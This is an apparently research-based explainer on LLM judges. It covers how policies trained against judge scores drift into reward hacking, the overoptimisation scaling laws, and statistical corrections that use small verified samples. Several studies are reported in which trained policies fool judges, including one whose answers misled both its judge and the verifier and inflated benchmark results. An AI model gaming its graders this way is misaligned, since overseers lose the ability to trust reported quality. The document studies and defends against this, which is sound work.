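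Direct comparison can also produce a winner when there is no real difference. The two judges Yagubyan tested gave the answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale, but still picked winners when asked to compare them. This does little harm in selection, since either of two equally good answers will do, but the winner shouldn't be taken as evidence that one answer is better.

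Averaging scores can reduce ties without comparing pairs of answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) examines replacing a judge's most likely score with the probability-weighted average of all its possible scores. Landesberg averaged scores from five separate runs, which cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose by only 3 points, so most of the ties were probably broken almost at random.

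### When overall agreement is the right measure

Overall correlation is useful when a team needs to compare answers to different prompts. To send the worst 5% of its chatbot's answers to human reviewers, for example, the team needs a judge that can identify which prompts got bad answers.

Overall agreement can be suitable for comparing whole policies, as Landesberg also says, but it is more direct to compare the judge's mean score for each policy with the verifier's. If every policy answers the same prompts, an easy prompt raises every policy's mean, so agreement about which prompts are easy doesn't help rank the policies.

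Weak agreement on single answers can still be enough to rank systems. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges each compared answers from nine systems in about 4,000 contests. The median kappa with human votes was only 0.217, but the median rank correlation was 0.667, so the judge and people agreed on the order of 30 of the 36 pairs of systems. That correlation was still below the study's preset threshold of 0.8.

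In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, uncorrected scores from GPT-4.1-nano ranked pairs of policies correctly 91% of the time on average. Four of the ten pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad policy, but the scores must have ranked the other six correctly about 85% of the time. These may be the same scores that recovered only 21% of the possible gain when used to choose between answers to one prompt.

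## The gap when a policy is trained against the judge

Reinforcement learning uses the judge's scores to change the model, whereas a chatbot that drafts several answers and shows the highest-scoring one uses them only to choose an answer. In each round of training, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to each prompt. The judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After a few hundred rounds, the policy's answers can be very different from the ones the team used to measure the judge's agreement with the verifier.

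### Why agreement before training doesn't last

When the judge accepts a bad answer, training reinforces it as strongly as a good one. In the earlier example, the verifier accepts 30% of the weak policy's answers. The judge has a false-positive rate of 0.30 and a false-negative rate of 0.05, so it rightly accepts 28.5% of all answers and wrongly accepts 21%. Suppose training eliminates every answer the judge rejects and keeps the rest in the same proportions.

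| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's mean | 0.300 | 0.576 |
| Judge's mean | 0.495 | 1.000 |
| Mean gap | +0.195 | +0.424 |
| Agreement rate | 0.775 | 0.576 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The policy is now much better and the judge hasn't changed, but the mean gap has more than doubled and the judge accepts every bad answer that remains. A growing gap therefore doesn't prove that the policy is getting worse.

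If bad answers that the judge accepts are easier to produce than good ones, they make up a growing share of the policy's answers during training. The verifier's mean score can then fall while the judge's mean score rises, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

With yes/no verdicts, the gap can't exceed 1 minus the verifier's mean, because the judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. Zhou (2026) stated this limit in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* and came close to it by training Qwen3 models on grade-school maths with their own verdicts as the reward. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%, so the gap grew from 52 to 74 points, out of a possible 80. A strict jury of judges from three families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, its false-positive rate stayed at zero throughout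 training. Zhou suppressed the models' reasoning, so the gap might be smaller in ordinary use.

### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are language models adapted to output a single number instead of text. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken too many human ratings, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, which served as the verifier. The judges were smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 90,000 of the 100,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled.

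Gao and colleagues then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They used reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*, which selects the answer the proxy scores highest out of *n*. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Their formulas relate the gold score R to the distance d that the policy has moved from its starting point. This distance is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With the starting score set to zero,

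best-of-*n*: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The policy scores highest where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-*n* this is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is βd. At twice the best distance for best-of-*n*, or about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning, the policy is no better than when it started.

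Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then checked it at *n* = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

The coefficient β fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same at every size. A larger proxy therefore allowed more training before the decline and produced a better policy at the peak, but it did not prevent the decline.

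The amount of training data for the proxy mattered as well. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since proposed one. They used a 70B gold model and proxies with 0.6B to 4B parameters. The best achievable improvement grew roughly as

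√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K exceeds about log M, moving the policy further brings no more improvement and risks a decline. Because the logarithm grows slowly, extra data helps only a little. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which raises the achievable improvement by about 25%.

These formulas describe reward models trained on the verifier's labels. An LLM judge is usually a general model with a grading prompt, so the numbers may not apply to LLM judges, although the effect of judge size seems to.

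### Small policies against judges of several sizes

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested ordinary LLM judges. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, as policies to solve grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, a standard dataset with an answer key. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the key. It was asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as its response. The key was the verifier, and Wang used it only to measure the results.

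Wang turned the judge's probabilities into verdicts with a fixed threshold, set before training so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. The table shows the share of answers to 200 test problems that the judge accepted minus the share that were correct, before training and after 150 steps. Wang reports both shares but not the difference. Accuracy before training was 0.33 for the 0.5B policy and 0.61 for the 1.5B policy.

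| Judge | Gap, 0.5B policy | Final accuracy, 0.5B policy | Gap, 1.5B policy | Final accuracy, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 → 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.24 → 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.14 → 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.05 → 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.04 → 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 → 0.58 | 0.30 | | |
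| OLMo-2 1B | 0.29 → 0.98 | 0.02 | | |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.26 → 0.73 | 0.21 | | |

The gap grew under every judge, and within each family it ended up smaller under the larger judge. Under the 7B Qwen judge, it grew only because the judge accepted more answers, while accuracy stayed the same. Under the 1.5B Qwen judge, the smaller policy also lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy.

A judge's gap before training did not reliably predict its gap afterwards. On the smaller policy, five of the judges started with gaps of 0.24 to 0.29 and finished with gaps of 0.58 to 0.98. On the larger policy, Llama 3.2 3B had the smallest initial gap, just below that of the 7B Qwen judge, but its final gap was almost three times as large as the Qwen judge's.

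Judges of similar size from different families also differed widely. Between the start of training and the last 50 of the 150 steps, the false-positive rate on the smaller policy's answers rose from 16% to 47% for the 7B Qwen judge, from 28% to 76% for the 8B Llama judge and from 27% to 89% for the 7B OLMo judge. Wang expresses each increase as a share of the increase that would have taken the rate to 100%, which gives 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

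Unlike in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, accuracy didn't clearly rise before it fell. No combination of policy and judge gained more than 4 points on average at any stage. To find out whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B policy then gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges seem to have limited its gains. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. The training method may not have been able to improve it much in 150 steps, even with a perfect grader. Still, its accuracy fell with most of the judges but not with the answer key.

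The large differences in the table are reliable, but the small ones may not be. Each combination had only two to four training runs, and an accuracy measured on 200 problems has a margin of error of about 7 points. A stricter threshold would also have made all the initial gaps smaller. The judges replied in one word, without reasoning, so these results may exaggerate the problem for judges that reason first.

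### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about why some judges stay more reliable than others when a policy is trained against them. Some attribute it to the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and others to how much more capable the judge is than the policy it grades. A team can keep one good judge if the first explanation is right, but will have to keep upgrading it if the second is, because a judge that works for today's policy may fail as the policy improves.

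Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's 67% and soon overtook it. It peaked at 72.6% and then declined, although the policy's reward kept rising. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key fell throughout training. With the answer key as the reward, the policy reached 77.3%.

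When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the decline came sooner. But this reduced both the judge's ability and its lead, so the result fits either explanation.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy to criticise its own solutions and showed the criticism to the judge. This raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, and most of the gain lasted. With the weakened judge, they added another round in which the policy replied to the criticism. The judge's verdicts correlated less with the answer key at the start than the standard judge's had with one round of criticism, but the correlation declined at a similar rate, and the policy became almost as accurate. They suggest that how fast a judge's accuracy declines may matter more than its initial accuracy. The decline came sooner when the judge was asked to compare two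 solutions, although this often helps when choosing among finished answers.

Wang tried to separate the two explanations by pairing judges and policies so that the larger lead didn't always go with the better judge. Wang measured a judge's ability by AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The lead was the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both on a logarithmic scale. The 3B Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the 0.5B policy, while the 7B judge led the 1.5B policy by only 1.49. Yet the 3B judge's false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. If the lead were what mattered, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long. A second pair of combinations gave the same result, at 19 and 37 steps.

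These comparisons are evidence against the lead, but they cover only four of the 12 combinations Wang tested. The next table gives rank correlations over all 12, with 95% intervals.

| | Judge's ability (AUC) | Judge's lead over the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Final increase in false-positive rate, as a share of the possible increase | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| Steps before the false-positive rate covers 30% of the distance to 100% | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

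Ability has the stronger correlation in both rows, but the differences between the two columns could be due to chance. There are three reasons why more certainty is hard to get from this design:

- The lead is the judge's ability minus a constant for each policy. With only two policies, the two measures mostly rise and fall together.
- The 12 combinations aren't independent, because they share judges and policies. The real intervals are therefore wider than those in the table.
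- The judge was at least as large as the policy in 11 of the 12, but the dispute is mainly about judges that are weaker than the policy.

In the remaining combination, Qwen3-0.6B judged the 1.5B policy. The judge was less than half the policy's size but hardly weaker, solving 58.5% of the test problems against the policy's 61%. Its false-positive rate rose about as fast as the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge's. Both rates ended close to 100%, which left little room for a difference between the judges.

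AUC, the measure of judge ability, also partly reflects the policy's strength, because Wang calculates it on the policy's own answers. All four judges that graded both policies had a lower AUC on the larger one, and the 1.5B Qwen judge's dropped from 0.74 to 0.68. This makes AUC a poor way to isolate the judge's contribution.

Gao and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing only the policy, comparing 1.2B and 6B policies against the same proxy. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Wang writes that this contradicts other internal findings at OpenAI, but the footnote in question is about how much data reward models need. Wang's own comparisons of the two policies gave mixed results.

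So far, the evidence favors the judge's ability, at least when the judge is no weaker than the policy. Nobody has yet run the same test with policies clearly stronger than their judges.

### Training against a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested judges that mark rubric criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with their panel of frontier models much more often than GPT-4o-mini had.

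Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, weighted by importance.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, first check → last check | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, range over the whole run | 15–21% | 19–28% |

By the end of training, most of the new gains with GPT-4o-mini as the judge were false. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share of false gains showed no upward trend. These shares probably overstate the effect of training, because a judge that changes its verdict at random also produces new gains. Random changes wouldn't explain the rise under GPT-4o-mini, though.

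The difference between the judges was larger during training than before it. In the earlier comparison with the panel, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B. During training, it produced about seven times as many false gains. This comparison is rough because the two figures use slightly different definitions of a mistake.

Training against the weak judge still helped at first. In medicine, the panel's average score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The judge's score kept rising as the panel's fell, so it gave no indication of when to stop training.

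Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no verifier. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much the probability of those answers drops when the rubric is removed. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, this drop shrinks. In all four runs, the signal reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

When the medical training was repeated under GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14B and 32B parameters, the share of false gains again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but they didn't exploit the judge noticeably more. This is further evidence that the lead isn't important, although each policy was trained only once.

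As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on 1,000 examples from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. GPT-4.1 graded the responses.

| Training step | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
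| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The choice of judge made no difference for the first 50 steps and only a small one up to step 200. After that, the policy trained against the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, got worse, while the policy trained against the strong judge kept most of its later gains. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the GPT-4o-mini policy lost 25% of its improvement, but the scores they report give 19%. A team that used the weak judge and stopped training at the right moment would have got about three-quarters of the benefit of using the strong one.

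Even the strong judge's results look much worse without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel's three models to compare the trained medical policy with the original model. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 2.9 lower for conciseness and 1.0 lower overall.

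The likely cause is that the rubrics give about 90% of their weight to things an answer should include and less than 9% to things it should avoid. The policy's answers became almost three times as long, and a better judge can't correct for faults that the rubric doesn't mention. The overall rating still fell less with the better judge. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it fell about twice as far in medicine and five times as far in science.

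The preference for the original model depends partly on the prompt Mahmoud and colleagues used. The version without a rubric told the models to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. No human experts compared the two sets of answers, but the result shows that the same three models can give opposite verdicts on a trained policy depending on whether they grade with the rubric. A small mean gap between two graders that share a rubric is weak evidence about overall quality.

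### Similar agreement, different policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that a judge's agreement with the verifier before policy training doesn't predict the result of that training, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their verifier, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7B to 14B parameters to predict these scores, then used each as the judge in training three policies of 4B to 8B parameters.

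Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges were trained on the verifier's written reasoning as well as its scores. The table shows each judge's agreement with the verifier, measured as Krippendorff's alpha, before the judge was used to train any policy. It also shows how the verifier rated the policies trained with that judge.

| Judge | Alpha before training | Verifier's scores for the trained policies |
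|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the verifier's rubrics | 0.897 | Similar decline |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 0.851 | Similar decline |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 0.860 | Similar decline |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from the verifier's reasoning | 0.859 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from the verifier's reasoning | 0.893 | Rose to a high level |

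The two 4B judges differ by less than 0.01 in alpha, but only one produced policies that the verifier scored highly. The 14B judge with rubrics, which had the highest alpha in the table, also failed to produce such policies. A team choosing a judge by agreement alone would have picked it and got worse policies, by the verifier's standard, than from the successful 4B judge.

The judge's own scores never revealed the gap. Nearly every policy ended with a near-maximum score from the judge it was trained against.

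Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, as Gao and colleagues also found. Even the 14B judge didn't prevent the decline, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. A 1.7B judge that reasoned did better than one that didn't, but the policies trained against it also declined eventually.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before each score. The judges' alphas were 0.799, 0.860 and 0.893, respectively. Policies were worst when trained against the version that reasoned least and, on average, best when trained against the one that reasoned most. The advantage of a small reasoning judge therefore requires many more tokens per verdict.

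The verifier's scores overstated the success of the reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the best-scoring policy, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained against the 4B reasoning judge, and found that they scored well by misleading both the judge and the verifier. They changed the verifier's instructions several times, but it kept giving these answers high scores.

The answers also misled GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model like the verifier. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent, the policy scored 89.6%. That put it above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), both far more capable models. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on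 difficult prompts, almost level with o3 on both.

Training had increased *s*, the share of answers that both graders get wrong in the earlier formula for agreement. The judge had learned to grade from the verifier's reasoning, so it may have picked up the same weaknesses, which the policy then exploited. The judge's mean and the verifier's mean were close at the end of training, but both were far too high. Grading a fresh sample with gpt-oss-120b would also have made the policy look successful, and Liu and colleagues discovered the problem only by reading the answers themselves.

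## Correcting a cheap judge with a small verified sample

A team can measure the mean gap between a judge's scores and the verifier's (judge minus verifier) on a small verified sample, then subtract it from the judge's average for all the answers. This corrects the average but doesn't change individual verdicts. Because the correction moves the average towards the verifier's, mistakes that both graders make remain.

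### The basic correction

The team grades all N answers with the judge, picks n of them at random, and grades those with the verifier too. The estimate of the verifier's mean is

corrected mean = (1/N) Σ J + (1/n) Σ (V − J)

where the first sum covers all the answers and the second covers only the verified ones. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge accepts 75% of 5,000 answers. In a random sample of 250, it wrongly accepts 10% and wrongly rejects 5%, so V − J averages −0.05 and the corrected mean is 70%.

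The sample has to be random. If the team verifies only doubtful answers, the average difference between the judge and the verifier will describe only those answers. The team can still verify doubtful answers more often if it knows each answer's chance of selection and gives less weight to the kinds it oversampled.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give the variance of this estimate as

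variance = Var(J)/N + Var(V − J)/n

This formula is exact when the two sums use separate answers, and close when the verified answers are a small part of the total. In the example, the variance is 0.1875/5,000 + 0.1475/250, which gives a 95% margin of error of ±4.9 percentage points. The 250 verified answers alone would give ±5.7. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the second term, so grading more answers with the judge would hardly reduce it.

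A weak judge can make the estimate worse than using the verified answers alone. If the two graders' scores are equally spread out, this happens when their correlation is below 0.5. The remedy is to multiply the judge's scores by a weight λ in both sums. The best weight is Cov(V, J)/Var(J), and the variance is then

variance = Var(V) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the verifier's scores. With a useless judge, λ is zero and the estimate is just the average of the verified answers. With unlimited judge grades, the correction cuts the number of verified answers needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²).

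The table applies this formula to 5,000 answers, 70% of which the verifier would accept. The weaker judge is the one in the example. The better judge wrongly accepts 2% of answers and wrongly rejects 1%.

| | No judge | Weaker judge | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the verifier | | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Margin of error with 250 verified answers | ±5.7 points | ±4.5 points | ±2.4 points |
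| Verified answers needed for ±3 points | 897 | 583 | 147 |
| Cost of those answers at $5 each | $4,485 | $2,915 | $735 |

A constant error in the judge's scores doesn't make the corrected estimate worse, because the correction removes it and it leaves the correlation with the verifier's scores unchanged. When estimating a single policy's average score, it also helps if the judge's scores reflect how hard each prompt is. But when estimating the difference between two policies on the same prompts, the judge has to predict how the verifier's score differs between the two answers to each prompt.

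### Correcting with error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction for yes/no verdicts, which comes from medical screening. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it accepts, or 1 minus the false-negative rate) and its specificity (the share of bad answers it rejects, or 1 minus the false-positive rate). If the verifier accepts a share p of the answers, the judge's pass rate q is

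q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This formula can use error rates measured on one policy to correct the judge's average on another policy with a different pass rate. The earlier judge, with a false-positive rate of 0.30 and a false-negative rate of 0.05, passed 82% of the strong policy's answers and 49.5% of the weak one's. The true shares of correct answers were 80% and 30%. A team that measured the 2-point gap on the strong policy and subtracted it from the weak policy's average would get 47.5%. With error rates from the strong policy, the formula gives (0.495 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30, the true share.

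The correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between policies. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the judge wrongly accepted 10% of policy A's bad answers and 40% of policy B's. Correcting B's pass rate of 73% with A's error rates gives (0.73 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 74%. The true figure is 60%, so the correction makes the estimate slightly worse, and B still looks better than A.

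The formula can also be imprecise, because it divides every sampling error by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Its variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/N + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of verified answers that the verifier rejects and accepts. The judge in the table of 1,000 answers had a sensitivity of 0.975 and a specificity of 0.40, so the formula multiplies errors by 1/0.375, or about 2.7. With 5,000 judged answers and 250 verified ones, 50 of them bad, the margin is ±8.9 points. The verified answers alone would give ±5.0, and the weighted correction ±4.3. The error-rate formula does worst because it ignores the pass rate in the verified sample, which is direct evidence about the policy if the sample comes from that policy.

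Lee and colleagues work out when their method beats using the same human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and half the answers are good, both must be at least 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. On Chatbot Arena, the method still removed most of the bias. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were wide, roughly ±9 to ±13 points.

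### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan use the judge's full score instead of a yes/no verdict. They first fit a curve on the verified sample that predicts the verifier's score from the judge's. The curve never falls, so a higher judge score never predicts a lower verifier score. They then average the curve's predictions over all the answers and add the average prediction error on the verified sample, as in the basic correction. To measure that error, they predict each answer's score with a curve fitted without that answer, because errors on the data used to fit a curve would look too small.

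In their test, with all 4,961 prompts and GPT-5 verifying 5% of the answers, the method put 99% of the pairs of policies in the right order. Over all sample sizes and verified shares, the average was 94%, compared with 91% for uncorrected scores. Most of the improvement came from giving the curve the length of each answer as a second input. Without length, the average was 92%, as expected, since putting every policy's scores through the same rising curve seldom changes the policies' order.

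The correction improved estimates of policy means far more than it improved rankings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in a policy mean fell from 0.083 to between 0.022 and 0.026. In 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals around uncorrected averages never contained the verifier's mean. These intervals were about ±0.008, a tenth of the typical uncorrected error. They accounted only for the limited number of answers, not for the judge's bias, so grading more answers would have narrowed them around the same wrong value.

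The confidence interval around a corrected average has to account for uncertainty in the fitted curve. When Landesberg and Narayan treated the curve as exact, their intervals contained the true mean only 15% to 52% of the time. This rose to about 95% when they added the prediction errors and refitted the curve on thousands of random resamples of the data. With 1,000 prompts and 5% verified, uncertainty about the curve made up around 90% of the total variance.

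Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the error-rate formula on 9,999 pairs of answers with human votes. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the typical error was 0.004 for the curve and 0.061 for the formula. In a second test, the errors were 0.009 and 0.032. But when they changed the share of positive votes in the verified sample from about 50% to 30% or 70%, the curve's estimates were off by 0.14 and the formula's by at most 0.007. The curve is the better choice when the verified sample resembles the answers the team wants to grade, but the formula is safer when the two sets differ only in their pass rate.

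### Testing whether a calibration transports

Landesberg and Narayan fitted their curve on one policy, Llama 3.3 70B with standard instructions, and reused it for the others. This works only if the calibration transports, meaning its errors also average zero on the new policy's answers. Transport can fail even when the prompts stay the same, because a new policy may write in a style that the judge overrates.

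Their test verifies a small sample from the new policy and averages V − f(J), the verifier's score minus the curve's prediction. If the average is significantly different from zero, the calibration has failed. The calibration passed for the other three ordinary policies but failed for the policy that gave bad answers on purpose. The average there was −0.31, so the calibrated judge overrated that policy by 31 points out of 100. The policy still ranked last, but its estimated score was useless. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini's calibrated scores for its own code were too high by 0.065.

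Passing the test rules out only a large shift. Landesberg and Narayan suggest verifying 50 to 200 answers per policy. If the curve's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average error has a margin of ±5.5 points with 50 answers and ±2.8 with 200. A team comparing policies 3 points apart could easily miss a shift big enough to reverse their ranking. The average error can also be zero because errors on different kinds of prompt cancel out, so the test may have to be repeated if the mix of prompts changes.

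When a policy fails, the team can add the measured shift to the policy's estimate. This corrects the estimate using the policy's own verified sample, so it needs no assumption about transport. A policy being trained against the judge probably needs this correction at every checkpoint.

### Why a judge no better than the policy saves at most half

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many verified answers any such correction can save. Their result applies under these conditions:

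- The judge and the verifier both give yes/no verdicts.
- The verified answers are a random sample of the policy's answers.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the prompts.
- The judge agrees with the verifier on at least half of the answers, but on no larger a share than the verifier accepts.

The last condition represents a judge that is no better than the policy. If grading an answer is as hard as producing one, the judge's agreement rate measures its ability and the share of accepted answers measures the policy's ability. Under these conditions, no correction can more than halve the number of verified answers needed, however many answers the judge grades.

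Dorner and colleagues first show that the weighted correction is the best possible unbiased estimate, so the saving can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²). The remaining step is to show that ρ² is at most one half. A condensed version of the argument starts with the share p of answers that the verifier accepts. Without the judge, the variance of the verifier's verdict is p(1 − p). Once the judge's verdict is known, the verifier accepts with some probability r, which takes one value after a "yes" from the judge and another after a "no". The variance that remains is the average of r(1 − r), so

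largest saving = p(1 − p) / average of r(1 − r)

Now suppose someone has to guess the verifier's verdict from the judge's. There are only four rules to choose from:

| Rule | Share of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Copy the judge | 1 − agreement rate, which is at least 1 − p |
| Say the opposite of the judge | The agreement rate, which is at least 0.5 |
| Always say "yes" | 1 − p |
| Always say "no" | p, which is at least 0.5 |

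Since p is at least 0.5, no rule beats always saying "yes", which is wrong on a share 1 − p of the answers. The best guess for a given judge verdict is wrong with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller, and r(1 − r) is never less than half of that. The remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − p)/2, and

largest saving ≤ p(1 − p) / [(1 − p)/2] = 2p ≤ 2

The judge's verdicts are still somewhat useful because they can show which answers are doubtful. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of a policy's answers and the judge agrees with it on 90%, wrongly accepting 5% and wrongly rejecting 5%. The verifier then accepts 94% of the answers the judge accepts and 50% of those the judge rejects. Using the judge's verdicts makes 250 verified answers as informative as about 312 would be without them, a gain of a factor of 1.25. A stricter judge with the same agreement rate, which rejects every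 bad answer and an equal number of good ones, reaches the limit of 1.8.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of answers the verifier has to check. A judge that accepted 90% of this policy's answers at random would agree with the verifier 82% of the time, but the verifier would have to check just as many answers as without it.

The limit on the saving rises when the judge is better than the policy. If the judge disagrees with the verifier half as often as the policy fails, the largest saving is fourfold, and if it disagrees a tenth as often, the largest saving is twentyfold. A judge can be better than the policy when the policy is weak, or when grading is much easier than answering, for example because the judge has a reference answer.

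Dorner and colleagues calculated how many verified labels a judge could save at most on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B supplied the answers used to mark other models. They could save more than half of the labels only when marking the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts could never save more than half of the expert labels, even for weak models. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings, but they exceeded half only for models weaker than the judge.

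### The 14-fold saving and the twofold limit

Landesberg and Narayan report that their method costs one-fourteenth as much as grading every answer with GPT-5. This is consistent with the twofold limit because the two figures measure different things.

| | 14-fold saving | Twofold limit |
|---|---|---|
| What becomes smaller | The total bill | The number of verified answers |
| Compared with | Verifying all 25,000 answers | Verified answers alone, at the same margin of error |
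| Verified sample | One sample, reused for five policies | A separate sample for each policy |
| Main target | The order of the policies | The mean of one policy |
| Cost of the judge | Included | Treated as zero |

Most of the 14-fold saving comes from verifying fewer answers. Having GPT-5 grade all 25,000 answers costs $55, while the corrected version costs $4.05, of which $3.50 goes to the judge. If the team dropped the judge and had GPT-5 grade 250 answers from each of the five policies, it would pay $2.75, a 20-fold saving. Like the corrected estimates, these would be less precise than estimates from all 25,000 answers.

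The small judge only slightly reduces the number of verified labels needed for a given precision. Its correlation with strong verifiers on these prompts seems to be just under 0.5, excluding the deliberately bad policy. By the formula 1/(1 − ρ²), this reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1.3, well below the twofold limit.

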